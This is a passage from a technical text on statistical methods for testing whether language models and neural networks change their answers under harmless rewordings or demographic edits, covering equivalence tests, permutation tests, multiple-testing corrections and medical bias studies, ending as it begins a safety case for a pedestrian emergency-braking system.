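4. Find the smallest gap |p̂ⱼ − p̂′|, and reject the tested wording if this gap exceeds ε.

The tested wording passes if its yes-rate is close to that of at least one rewording. Statisticians call the assumption behind such a test a composite null because it allows a set of values instead of just one.

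The tolerance comes partly from the model's behaviour, as in *DeepTest*, and has a similar drawback. A model that reacts strongly to harmless rewordings gets a wide tolerance. In one published run, the estimated yes-rates of the rewordings ranged from 89.8% to 100%. The procedure set ε to 8.5 points, so a wording with a yes-rate of 82% could still pass.

Acharyya and colleagues tried three wordings, allowing a 10% false alarm rate. The test greatly reduced the unwanted rejections of "R.A. Fisher was a statistician". It readily rejected "eugenicist" in place of "statistician", but needed a larger budget to reject "geneticist" reliably. A tester can use the same comparison for demographic edits, checking whether changing a patient's gender alters the answers more than a paraphrase does.

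### Splitting the budget between rewordings and repeats

If the model can supply only a fixed number of answers, m × r, the tester has to choose between more rewordings, which cover the harmless range better, and more repeats, which make each measured yes-rate more accurate.

Suppose first that the tester knows every yes-rate exactly, and that the harmless ones are spread evenly between a and b. Then the number of rewordings must satisfy

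m ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − ε/(b − a)),

where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. This is the formula for the number of clean loan applicants, with the flip rate replaced by ε/(b − a). That ratio is the lowest chance that a random rewording lands within ε of a harmless tested wording, and a false alarm occurs only if all m rewordings miss. With a range of 20 points, an ε of 2 points and α = 10%, the tester needs 22 rewordings.

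Because the tester has to estimate the rates, the main theorem gives a looser bound for large r:

false-alarm rate ≤ (1 − (ε − √(ln r / r)) / (b − a))ᵐ + 2m/√r.

Sampling error effectively narrows ε by √(ln r / r), and the last term accounts for the chance that some estimated gap is off by more than that. Keeping the last term below 0.1 takes more than 400m² repeats per rewording. With m = 20 rewordings, that is more than 160,000 repeats each, or 3.2 million answers in total.

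The procedure first estimates a and b from a pilot of 20 rewordings with 50 answers each. It then tries several values of ε and, among the combinations of ε, m and r that meet the bound, picks the one with the highest guaranteed average power. The theorems guarantee that the false-alarm rate ends up no higher than α as the budget grows. If ε also shrinks and r grows faster than m², the chance of rejecting any wording whose true yes-rate lies outside the harmless range approaches 100%. The proofs assume that the harmless yes-rates are evenly spread, but the researchers' own histogram shows that they are not.

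The guarantee also doesn't quite cover the published run, which used 26 rewordings with 192,307 answers each. At those values, the last term alone is about 0.12, above the 10% level. The printed algorithm has 2m/r in place of 2m/√r, which may be why it accepted this setting. The number 26 is also odd, because the formula for m gives 2 with the reported ε and range, and the algorithm's minimum is 20. The formula gives 26 only if b − a is 1.

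The true false-alarm rate is probably well below 12%, because the last term comes from a crude inequality. By the normal approximation, about 7,200 answers per wording would keep nearly every estimated gap within two points of the truth. Most of the 5 million answers are needed only for the proof. The full experiment took about 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost about $200.

### Free text: similarity scores and a permutation test

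Free-text answers have no yes-rate to compare. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare the similarity of answers instead. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, has five steps:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed one.
2. Turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
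3. Collect the similarities between all pairs of original answers in one distribution, P₀, and the similarities between each original answer and each changed answer in another, P₁.
4. Calculate the distance ω between P₀ and P₁, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.
5. Pool all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and recalculate ω. Repeat this B times.

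The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with ω at least as large as the observed value) / (1 + B).

The last step is a permutation test. If the change had no effect, it doesn't matter which answers are labeled "original", so the observed ω should be typical of the values from random splits. The test requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions and no further answers from the model. The tester has to shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because scores that share an answer are correlated.

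In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked a healthcare question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". They expected four medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and four non-medical roles, such as comedian and child, to change them. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, no medical role had a significant effect, and five of the eight results for the non-medical roles were significant. For Gemma-2-9B, three medical roles had a significant effect, but none of the non-medical roles did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust.

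An appendix shows that the result for the medical roles depends on the embedding. The figures in the appendix's first column match the main results for GPT-3.5. A star marks a significant change (p < 0.05).

| Role | Ada embedding | Jasper | Stella | Kalm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.21 | 0.07* | 0.07* | 0.03* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.17 | 0.09* | 0.08* | 0.05* |
| Comedian | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.31* | 0.23* |
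| Robot from the future | 0.26* | 0.04* | 0.04* | 0.05* |

The doctor role passes with Ada, the embedding used in most of the experiments, but fails with each of the other three, even though ω is smaller with them. The size of ω therefore has no fixed meaning, and a tester can't reuse one embedding's tolerance for another. The result also depends on the choice of distance. All four medical roles differ significantly from the baseline by energy distance, another way of comparing distributions, but none does by Jensen-Shannon divergence.

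Rauba and colleagues state that a non-significant result means only that the chosen similarity score detected no shift in meaning. If an embedding places "take aspirin" close to "do not take aspirin", the test can miss a reversal of medical advice.

The method also has a blind spot that no embedding can cure, because it never compares the changed answers with each other. Suppose the answers are only yes or no, with yes-rates p before the change and q after it. The share of matching pairs differs between P₁ and P₀ by

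(2p − 1)(q − p).

If the original yes-rate is 50%, this is zero for every q, so the test would usually pass a changed prompt that produces yes every time. Adding the similarities between pairs of changed answers fixes this. The energy test, which Acharyya and colleagues tried on free text, includes these similarities but still rejected "R.A. Fisher" far too often, so free text also needs an allowance for harmless rewordings.

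Another experiment by Rauba and colleagues comes closer to such an allowance. They asked models for advice on heart disease and made two kinds of edit to the patient's record. Control edits, such as a new name, should not change the advice, whereas target edits, such as a different cholesterol level, should. They counted how often the test detected a change in each group. The test flags the most target edits for Phi-3 when it is allowed to flag 1% of control edits, and for Mistral-7B when it is allowed to flag 5%. Unlike a single p-value, these counts also show whether a model's advice changes when it should.

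### Networks whose training is random

Testers first compared samples of outputs in other kinds of software, such as simulations, which also give random results. According to *Testing randomized software by means of statistical hypothesis tests* (2007), earlier testers had applied hypothesis tests to these results only when they knew theoretical values for the output distribution. In the same year, Guderlei and Mayer removed that requirement with statistical metamorphic testing, in which the tester collects outputs for an input and for a changed copy of it, then compares the two samples with a hypothesis test.

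Training a neural network also involves randomness, because the weights start at random values. In *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, Faqeer ur Rehman and Izurieta (2025) applied the method to two programs that train networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They edited all the images, including the training images, in seven ways, such as blurring, mirroring and adding scattered dots. For each edit, they trained 30 networks on the original images and 30 on the edited ones, then compared the two groups' predictions for each test image. The test therefore checks the training program for bugs and doesn't certify any single trained network.

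They planted seven faults in each program and found six in both. Comparing probabilities was more sensitive than comparing diagnoses. In the first program, blurring exposed one fault when they compared diagnoses with a chi-square or Fisher's exact test, and five when they compared probabilities with a t-test or a permutation test. Thirty networks per group is a small sample for comparing diagnoses. If all 30 original networks diagnose pneumonia, Fisher's test reaches the 5% level only when at least six of the other 30 give a different diagnosis.

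The number of false alarms is less clear. The researchers checked that the edits did not significantly affect the overall accuracy of the fault-free programs, but they don't report running the image-by-image tests on them. With 624 test images and a 5% significance level, up to about 31 images would show a significant difference by chance.

No test detected one fault in each program. The fault made all the trained networks give the same label and probability for every image, so editing the images could not change the outputs.

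### Two one-sided tests

None of the tests above is an equivalence test. The usual one, a pair of one-sided tests, is known as TOST. For an estimated gap d, a standard error SE and a margin δ, the tester calculates

- (d + δ)/SE, which must exceed 1.645 to rule out a true gap of −δ or lower;
- (d − δ)/SE, which must be below −1.645 to rule out a true gap of δ or higher.

The system passes only if both tests succeed, so the larger of the two p-values decides, as *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) explains. Running two tests doesn't raise the chance of a false pass above 5%, because the true gap can't lie beyond both ends of the margin at once. The two conditions combine into one:

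|d| + 1.645 × SE < δ.

For the Fisher wordings, d is 7.8 points and the standard error is about 0.1. The pair fails with a margin of 5 points and passes with a margin of 10. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of faster and slower ways to run a control model, distinguishes three outcomes. Two methods are equivalent if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin and different if it lies entirely outside. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. By this rule, the two Fisher wordings are different with a 5-point margin.

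How many answers does a pass require? Suppose both wordings have a true yes-rate of 0.9. The standard error is then √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n). For 90% power, d must satisfy the condition in 90% of samples, and 90% of estimates fall within 1.645 standard errors of zero. Two lots of 1.645 standard errors therefore have to fit inside the margin:

n = 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.05² ≈ 780 answers per wording.

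A margin of 2 points would take about 4,900 answers per wording, and a margin of 1 point about 19,500.

The second 1.645 puts half of the permitted 10% of failures on each side, because an estimate can miss in either direction. For 80% power the correct value is 1.28, but Singh uses 0.84, which allows for misses in one direction only. When there is no true difference, Singh's sample sizes therefore give about 60% power.

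The next table compares this equivalence test with an ordinary difference test at the 5% level, using the normal approximation.

| True gap | Equivalence test passes, 780 answers | Difference test finds a gap, 780 answers | Equivalence test passes, 78,000 answers | Difference test finds a gap, 78,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 5% | over 99% | 5% |
| 1 point | 83% | 10% | over 99% | over 99% |
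| 2 points | 63% | 26% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 points | 37% | 51% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 points | 5% | 91% | 5% | over 99% |

With 78,000 answers, a 1-point gap is almost always both statistically significant and within the margin, as the gap was for Müller and colleagues' speech detector. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) fixes a separate rule for each test before its main runs.

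The figure of 780 assumes no true gap. If the true gap is 2 points, 90% power requires about 1,700 answers per wording, and if it is 4 points, about 15,400. Singh notes that the required number grows without limit as the gap approaches the margin. All these answers are to a single question, so a claim about questions in general still requires a sample of questions.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) defends a margin of 5 points by noting that its two groups of models lie 30 to 48 points apart, and repeats the test at 3 and 7. The comparison shows that 5 points is relatively small, but it doesn't establish how large a gap does harm. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also uses a margin of 5 points, which equals the smallest effect that would support the rival explanation. The paper concedes that passing the test is compatible with an effect of about that size.

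### When an equivalence test is uninformative

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had language models play a game in which an agent can pay to discover a hidden danger in a partner's task and post a warning. One experiment changed only whether the warnings showed who wrote them. It covered 13 models and six measures, such as the share of games where the team succeeded. Each model played 45 matched pairs of games, in three replicates of 15.

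Malenfant ran TOST on the three replicate differences with a margin of 5 points. Three values leave two degrees of freedom, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 2.920. With s as the standard deviation of the three differences, the condition becomes

|mean difference| + 2.920 × s/√3 < 5 points.

Even with a mean difference of zero, s has to be below about 3 points. Only 10 of the 78 combinations of model and measure passed, and none did after correction for multiple tests.

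Three replicates can't establish a difference either, at least with the permutation test that Malenfant used for single results. That test reverses the signs of the replicate differences. Three signs have only eight combinations, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.25. For example, showing the author's name lowered one model's success rate by 22.2 points, and the p-value was 0.25, the lowest possible.

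Many combinations had the same difference in all three replicates. The standard error is then zero, so any mean difference below 5 points would pass with apparent certainty. Malenfant rightly doesn't count these cases as evidence of equivalence. For the model Command R7B, all six measures were identical across replicates, including a 10-point rise in unsafe choices. The three replicates were probably near-copies of one run and so added little information.

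Ten of the models never succeeded as a team, with or without names, so the difference in their success rates was exactly zero. Even if the 45 pairs were independent, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the flip rate would be 6.4%, which is above the margin. More games would lower that bound, but the result would still describe models that always fail. After further training on example games, one of these models, OLMo-7B, had a success rate of 42.2% with anonymous warnings and 35.6% with named ones. That gap is uncertain, but it shows that the earlier zero difference was not evidence of invariance in a model that can succeed.

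*Making two action heads agree* (2026) guards against this problem by dividing the measured effect by the system's capacity to respond, and treats the equivalence test as uninformative when that capacity is close to zero. Someone testing a language model can check for the same problem with an edit that ought to change the answer, such as the new cholesterol level in Rauba and colleagues' patient records. If the answers don't respond to that edit, stability under a harmless edit is no reason to pass the model.

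## Patient gender in medical questions: testing many attributes at once

Harmless rewordings can also serve as a baseline for a whole set of questions. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, used 919 questions in which gender doesn't matter medically. The questions came from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that each describe a patient and offer four answers. A DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without changing the gender.

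Next to the 14.1%, the 14.9% looks more like a sign that the model reacts to almost any edit than like evidence of gender bias. On its own, it would look like strong evidence of bias. Medical tests usually cover several attributes and several kinds of question, so some differences will look significant by chance. The usual corrections for this can make it easier for a biased system to pass.

### A paraphrase of the same length

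An edit to a patient's gender also changes the wording, and the model may be reacting to the wording. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, show an extreme case. They put a fixed description of race, sex and age in front of exam questions, so one question introduced a 45-year-old white man and then went on to describe a woman of 25. MedGemma, a medical model, changed its answer. The study counted 1,097 changed answers in 5,400 comparisons, but it had no neutral prefix for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of them race or sex caused. (The totals give a rate of 20.3%, although the paper's rates for its six models average 36%.)

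Yang and colleagues build a matching paraphrase for each edited description:

1. Measure how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the gender edit changes, as a share of the original.
2. Ask GPT-5.2 to reword the original without changing its meaning, altering the same share of tokens to within half a percentage point.
3. Try up to 50 times. If no attempt comes close enough, keep the nearest one that doesn't exceed the target.

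In one description, changing "28F" to "28M" alters one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase changes "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". The two edits need to be similar in length because longer edits cause more flips. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed Llama-3.1-8B's advice on whether patients could manage at home in 6% of cases, while paraphrasing 60% changed it in 14%.

They compare the two kinds of edit with five measures, including the flip rate. Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. The other two measures use the model's probabilities, P before the edit and Q after it:

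KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log(P(k)/Q(k)), summed over the possible answers k,

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer does not flip, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each description, the researchers subtract the JSD for the paraphrase from the JSD for the gender edit, then test whether the average difference is above zero. For flip rates, they resample the descriptions to get a p-value.

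The table gives the results for MedQA. The intervals are approximate, worked back from the published p-values.

| DeepSeek-R1 model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase | Extra flips in points (90% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.8 (−1.3 to 2.9) | 0.27 |
| 70B | 7.4% | 6.0% | 1.4 (0.1 to 2.7) | 0.04 |

This test looks for a difference, so the 8B model's non-significant result doesn't prove that gender and wording have equal effects. Gender could still add almost 3 points. The result is significant only for the larger model, but the two models' intervals overlap almost completely, so the data don't show that the models differ in this respect. Part of every rate in the table may also be random variation between runs. The paper reports repeated runs of unchanged prompts only for another dataset, MedPerturb.

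### MedPerturb with a baseline

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and 36 medical students responded to edited patient descriptions. The edits included swapping the patient's gender, removing it, and adding uncertain words such as "maybe" or colourful ones such as "wow". Students and models answered three yes/no questions about each patient: whether to manage at home, whether to see a clinician, and whether to order a test or referral. The mutual information between answers before and after an edit was lower for the models than for the students. The researchers concluded that gender and style influence models more than people.

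Yang and colleagues repeated this part of the study on 100 patient descriptions with two Llama models and added the paraphrases. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models make 120 tests. They counted a result as significant if p was below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, to correct for the 12 combinations of edit and question. Only 5 of the 120 tests met this threshold, all for colourful language with the 8B model. In that model, the share of home-care answers that flipped was 17 percentage points higher with colourful language than with the paraphrases.

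They also measured the noise floor by sampling ten answers to each prompt. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than chance would. In 12 of those 14, it did not change them significantly more than a paraphrase did. Two of the 12 were gender swaps on the 70B model, so swapping gender changes that model's answers, but not measurably more than rewording does. The two comparisons use different statistics, and the researchers don't claim that the paraphrases alone explain why all 12 effects lost significance.

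To check that their method can find an effect, they swapped the gender and asked "Is this patient male?" Every measure detected the change. But this edit flipped 87% of the 8B model's answers, so the check is weak evidence that the method can detect small effects. Suppose gender swaps and paraphrases each flip 6% of answers, independently of each other. With 100 descriptions and no observed difference, the 95% upper confidence bound on the extra flips from gender would be about 5.5 points, almost as large as the 6% paraphrase baseline.

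The paraphrases are also imperfect. One turned "Should I be worried?!" into "should I be worried or consider this urgent?", which arguably changes the meaning. Flips caused by such changes raise the baseline and can hide a real effect of the attribute. For colourful language, the comparison instead exaggerates the harm, because those edits often rewrite most of the text while some of the paraphrases fall far short of the target length.

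### What survives of the original claim

The reanalysis casts more doubt on MedPerturb's explanation, that models rely on cues about gender and style, than on its comparison of models with people. A model that overreacts to every rewording may well be less stable than a clinician. Testing this would require human answers to the paraphrases, which nobody has collected.

The original comparison has a different problem because it measures stability by mutual information. A model that answers yes every time, before and after the edit, never flips, but its mutual information is 0, the lowest possible value. Llama-3.1-8B recommended a test or referral for 99% of the unedited descriptions, which limits its mutual information to 0.056. Someone who says yes half the time can reach 0.69. The students' answers were less one-sided than the models', so the measure may account for some of the students'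 apparent stability.

Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, followed up by testing ten practising physicians and five models, measuring accuracy instead. They took the majority view of three physicians on the unedited case as the correct answer. To exclude edits that changed the medical facts, they kept only cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the edit. On these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0.

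This is good evidence that the models are unstable. But the comparison favours the physicians, because the filter removes the cases on which the physicians' answers changed. For gender edits, it removed between 10% and 23% of cases, depending on the question and the edit. No physician saw two versions of a case, so many of these changes probably reflect disagreement between physicians. The study has no paraphrase baseline for either group.

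### Effects with a direction

A flip rate doesn't show whether the flips put one group at a disadvantage, as Young and Matthews's results for emergency patients showed. The other four measures that Yang and colleagues applied to MedPerturb don't either, so none of the five shows whether changing the patient from a man to a woman makes a referral more or less likely.

The same limitation affects their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions about people. They used 70 of its scenarios and compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 variations in age, race or gender. The log-odds of an answer with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). Making the person Black raised the 70B model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. But none of the 14 variations changed the answers significantly more than a paraphrase did. The tests measured the size of each change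 but not its direction, so they do not rule out a consistent advantage or disadvantage for one group.

A test for consistent shifts in one direction also needs a baseline. Researchers gave GPT-2 Large, a much older model, the 50 descriptions of patients in pain that make up Q-Pain. After correction, 5 of 28 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in how likely the model was to refuse treatment, and in three of those five Asian men fared worse. But matched paraphrases also shifted the average significantly in 18 of 28 comparisons, so rewording can shift answers consistently in one direction. This casts doubt on race as the cause, although the effects of race and rewording could differ in size even if both are significant.

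Their test on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, handles direction better. A model had to decide whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For each biography, Δ is the log-odds of "professor" after the gender swap minus the log-odds after the paraphrase. The researchers fitted

Δ = β × d + error,

with d = +1 for a swap from man to woman and −1 for the reverse. The sample had equal numbers in each direction, so any effect that both swaps share cancels out and β captures only the effect of gender.

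For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰. Making the person a woman lowered the odds of "professor" by almost 40%. The log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. Gender swaps flipped answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. A flip-rate test might reasonably pass this model, but software that ranked people by score would reproduce the bias.

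The direction of a difference in accuracy can also mislead a tester who compares only groups. In Gourabathina and colleagues' follow-up study, MedGemma was less accurate for female patients than for male patients when judging whether they needed a visit. The gap remained after the swap, when those same female patients were described as men, so it seems to depend on the cases and not the stated gender.

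### Three corrections for many tests

If 20 attributes have no effect and a tester checks each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%,

assuming that the tests are independent. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers the same problem in drug trials, where a company may measure many outcomes and could find a benefit in one of them by luck. There are three common corrections for m tests at level α:

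- Bonferroni counts a result as significant only if p ≤ α/m. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below α.
- Holm sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with α/m, α/(m − 1), α/(m − 2) and so on, stopping at the first that misses. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.
- Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most iα/m, and counts that result and all smaller ones. It allows some false alarms but keeps their expected share among the findings at or below α, provided that the tests are independent or positively related.

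The 14 DiscrimEval comparisons for the 70B model show how these methods differ. At the 5% level, seven p-values would be significant without correction, but none is significant under any of the three methods. The table shows the eight smallest p-values and uses a 10% level, where the methods disagree.

| Rank | Change from a white 60-year-old man | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
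|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | age 20 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 2 | Black | 0.032 | 0.0071 | 0.0077 | 0.0143 |
| 3 | age 40 | 0.039 | 0.0071 | 0.0083 | 0.0214 |
| 4 | age 90 | 0.042 | 0.0071 | 0.0091 | 0.0286 |
| 5 | age 100 | 0.044 | 0.0071 | 0.0100 | 0.0357 |
| 6 | age 80 | 0.047 | 0.0071 | 0.0111 | 0.0429 |
| 7 | female | 0.048 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 |
| 8 | Native American | 0.089 | 0.0071 | 0.0143 | 0.0571 |

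Bonferroni and Holm accept only age 20, whose p-value is so close to the threshold that rounding could reverse the result. Benjamini-Hochberg accepts the first seven because the seventh p-value is below its threshold, even though the second to sixth are above theirs.

These seven aren't real discoveries, because each published p-value is the smallest of five, one for each measure. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by 5, after which none of the 14 is significant at the 10% level under any of the methods.

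The tester also has to decide which tests to correct together. Yang and colleagues corrected their 120 MedPerturb tests in ten groups of 12, one group for each combination of measure and model. If the groups were independent and no edit had any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm across all ten could be as high as 40%. Correcting for all 120 tests at once would lower the threshold to 0.0004, and the flip-rate result for colourful language (p = 0.001) would no longer be statistically significant.

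### When a correction helps the system pass

Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, call this area of statistics "quite confused (and confusing!)". A false alarm in a drug trial lets a useless drug pass, whereas one in a difference test of a language model fails a harmless model. Correcting for false alarms in a difference test therefore makes it easier for both harmless and biased models to pass.

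The loss of power is large in small samples. The table shows the chance that a comparison of flip rates on 100 descriptions detects a real excess of gender flips over paraphrase flips. The calculation treats the two kinds of flip as independent and uses the normal approximation.

| True flip rate, gender | True flip rate, paraphrase | Detected at 0.05 | Detected at 0.05/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 28% | 6% |
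| 20% | 10% | 64% | 26% |
| 30% | 10% | 98% | 84% |

A model that changes its answer twice as often when gender changes as when wording changes would usually pass after the Bonferroni correction. Measures based on probabilities do better. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, tests using JSD and KL divergence detected moderate effects that tests using the flip rate almost always missed. But a developer could still weaken any such test by adding attributes that obviously have no effect, because the Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.0025 with 20 attributes to 0.0005 with 100.

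Large effects remain after correction when the sample is large. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues that gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and the main patterns remained after correction.

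### Requiring every attribute to pass

In an equivalence test, the dangerous error is a false pass. Suppose a system must pass a separate test at the 5% significance level for each of 20 attributes. If its true flip rate for gender is at or above the limit, it has at most a 5% chance of passing the gender test, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. The same is true whichever attribute has too high a flip rate, even if the tests aren't independent.

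Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests in an equivalence test need none. Drug trials have a similar rule for what the FDA calls "co-primary" endpoints, where the drug must show a benefit on every endpoint. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's "Blood Simple" with a response by Senn*, distinguish the intersection-union test from the union-intersection method, in which each test must be stricter than 5% to keep the overall error rate at 5%, as is usual when one success among several is enough.

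Without the correction, good systems fail more often. In the table, the limit is 1% for each attribute and the true flip rate is 0.1% for all 20. The last column assumes that results for different attributes are independent.

| Plan for each attribute | Passes one attribute | Passes all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 299 pairs, no flips allowed | 74% | 0.3% |
| 628 pairs, up to two flips | 97% | 59% |
| 773 pairs, up to three flips | 99% | 85% |

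The tester can fix this by using larger samples, without changing the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction here would only make good systems fail more often.

The upper confidence bounds need a correction if a reader will rely on all of them at once, for example on 0.4% for gender, 0.7% for race, and so on for 20 attributes. If each bound holds 95% of the time and they are independent, all 20 hold together only about 36% of the time. The tester needs no correction to state with 95% confidence that every true flip rate is below 1%, provided all 20 bounds come out below 1%.

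The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 attributes, which raises the confidence of each bound to 99.75%. For an attribute with no flips, a bound of 1% then takes 597 pairs instead of 299. The tester needs the same correction to approve a system only for the attributes it passes. Without it, a system exactly at the limit on all 20 would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one false approval. Dividing a limit on dangerous flips among the attributes is a separate problem, which depends on how often each change occurs in use.

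### Choosing attributes after seeing the results

All these guarantees assume that the tester fixed the attributes, measures and limits in advance. If a system fails on dialect and the developer then drops dialect from the list, passing the remaining tests is not evidence that the system is invariant to dialect. In a difference test, a researcher may be tempted to report only the strongest result. If none of 20 attributes has an effect, and each is tested independently at the 5% level, that result will be statistically significant 64% of the time unless the researcher corrects for multiple testing.

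Repeating a failed test also weakens it. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts on fresh samples. A developer who expects to need three attempts can divide the 5% among them beforehand. Retraining the model and testing it on the same descriptions is worse, because the retraining may correct the model's errors on those descriptions but not on similar ones.

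In its draft guidance on multiple endpoints, the FDA accepted that new analyses of a failed drug trial can suggest hypotheses, but wrote that "they do not yield definitive results", according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The equivalent for an invariance test is to treat the surprising result for an attribute as a hypothesis and test that attribute again on new descriptions.

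### Combinations of attributes

A system that passes when each attribute changes alone can still fail when two change together. Suppose a model refers patients with a score of at least 0.50, and one patient scores 0.45. If changing the gender adds 0.03 and changing the insurance adds another 0.03, the model refers the patient only when both change.

A tester can try every combination of values when there are only a few attributes. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, with two values each. This produced 32 versions of each of 19 cases. The study ran every prompt 25 times and collected 45,600 responses in total. With twenty two-valued attributes, each case would have more than a million versions.

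Twenty attributes make only 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2). Showing a flip rate below 1% for every pair takes at least 190 × 299 = 56,810 clean comparisons. If the system must pass on every pair, the tester needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If all 190 bounds must hold together, each pair needs 821 clean comparisons instead of 299.

Testing one random pair of attributes per patient takes far fewer comparisons, since 299 without a flip are enough to bound the average flip rate over all pairs. But a pair that flips the answer every time adds only 1/190, or about 0.5%, to that average, so a system could meet a 1% limit on average and still flip its answer for every patient with that combination.

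A tester can also bound the flip rate for a pair of attributes by changing them one at a time. If the answer after both changes differs from the original, it must have changed in at least one of the two steps, so the flip rate for the pair can't exceed the sum of the rates for the steps. A 1% limit on each step gives a 2% limit for the pair. The second step has to start from patients whose first attribute has already changed, which an ordinary test of single attributes doesn't cover. For all 20 attributes, the same method gives a limit of 20%, which is too loose to be much use.

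### No more sensitive than to a paraphrase

The paraphrase rate helps a developer decide what to repair. If changing the patient's gender flips far more answers than rewording the question does, the problem is the model's sensitivity to gender. If the rates are similar, the developer should probably make the model's answers more stable in general.

The comparison with rewording makes a poor pass mark. By that standard, the 8B DeepSeek model does better on MedQA than the 70B one, because only the 70B model changed its answers significantly more often for gender than for wording. Yet the 8B model changed its answer for one patient in seven when the gender changed, twice as often as the 70B model. A developer could also help a model pass by making its answers less consistent when questions are reworded, just as a less accurate steering network got a wider tolerance in *DeepTest*.

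Each of these questions has one right answer, which gender should not affect. If the model's answer flips when the gender is swapped, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A flip rate of 14.9% therefore means that the model gets at least about 7.5% of answers wrong, averaged over the original and swapped versions. These errors matter to patients whether the word "she" or a change of phrasing caused them.

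Setting a limit on the flip rate itself avoids these problems. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate after a gender swap is about 17% for the 8B model and 9% for the 70B model. Whether either bound is low enough depends on what happens to a patient who gets the wrong answer.

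## Pedestrian emergency braking: where published safety cases get their pass marks

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Ideally, a reader could trace each pass mark in it back to the harm an error would cause. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, published because researchers had no open example to study. Most of its pass marks come from earlier work, and none comes from a calculation of harm.

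SMIRK works only in a driving simulator. When the radar shows that the car will hit something within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image and draws a box around what it finds. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects the detection if that part of the image differs too much from the training data. If the detection passes this test and a few sanity checks, SMIRK brakes at full power. The conditions are deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

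### From two hazards to six pass marks

The team began with a workshop on what could go wrong, where they identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). Both can be fatal, but the driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, whereas they can't counteract ghost braking.

The team derived one system requirement from these hazards: SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. They then split it into two requirements, neither of which allows any errors. The detector must find the pedestrian in all valid scenarios once the radar gives its four-second warning, and it must reject objects that don't resemble the training data.

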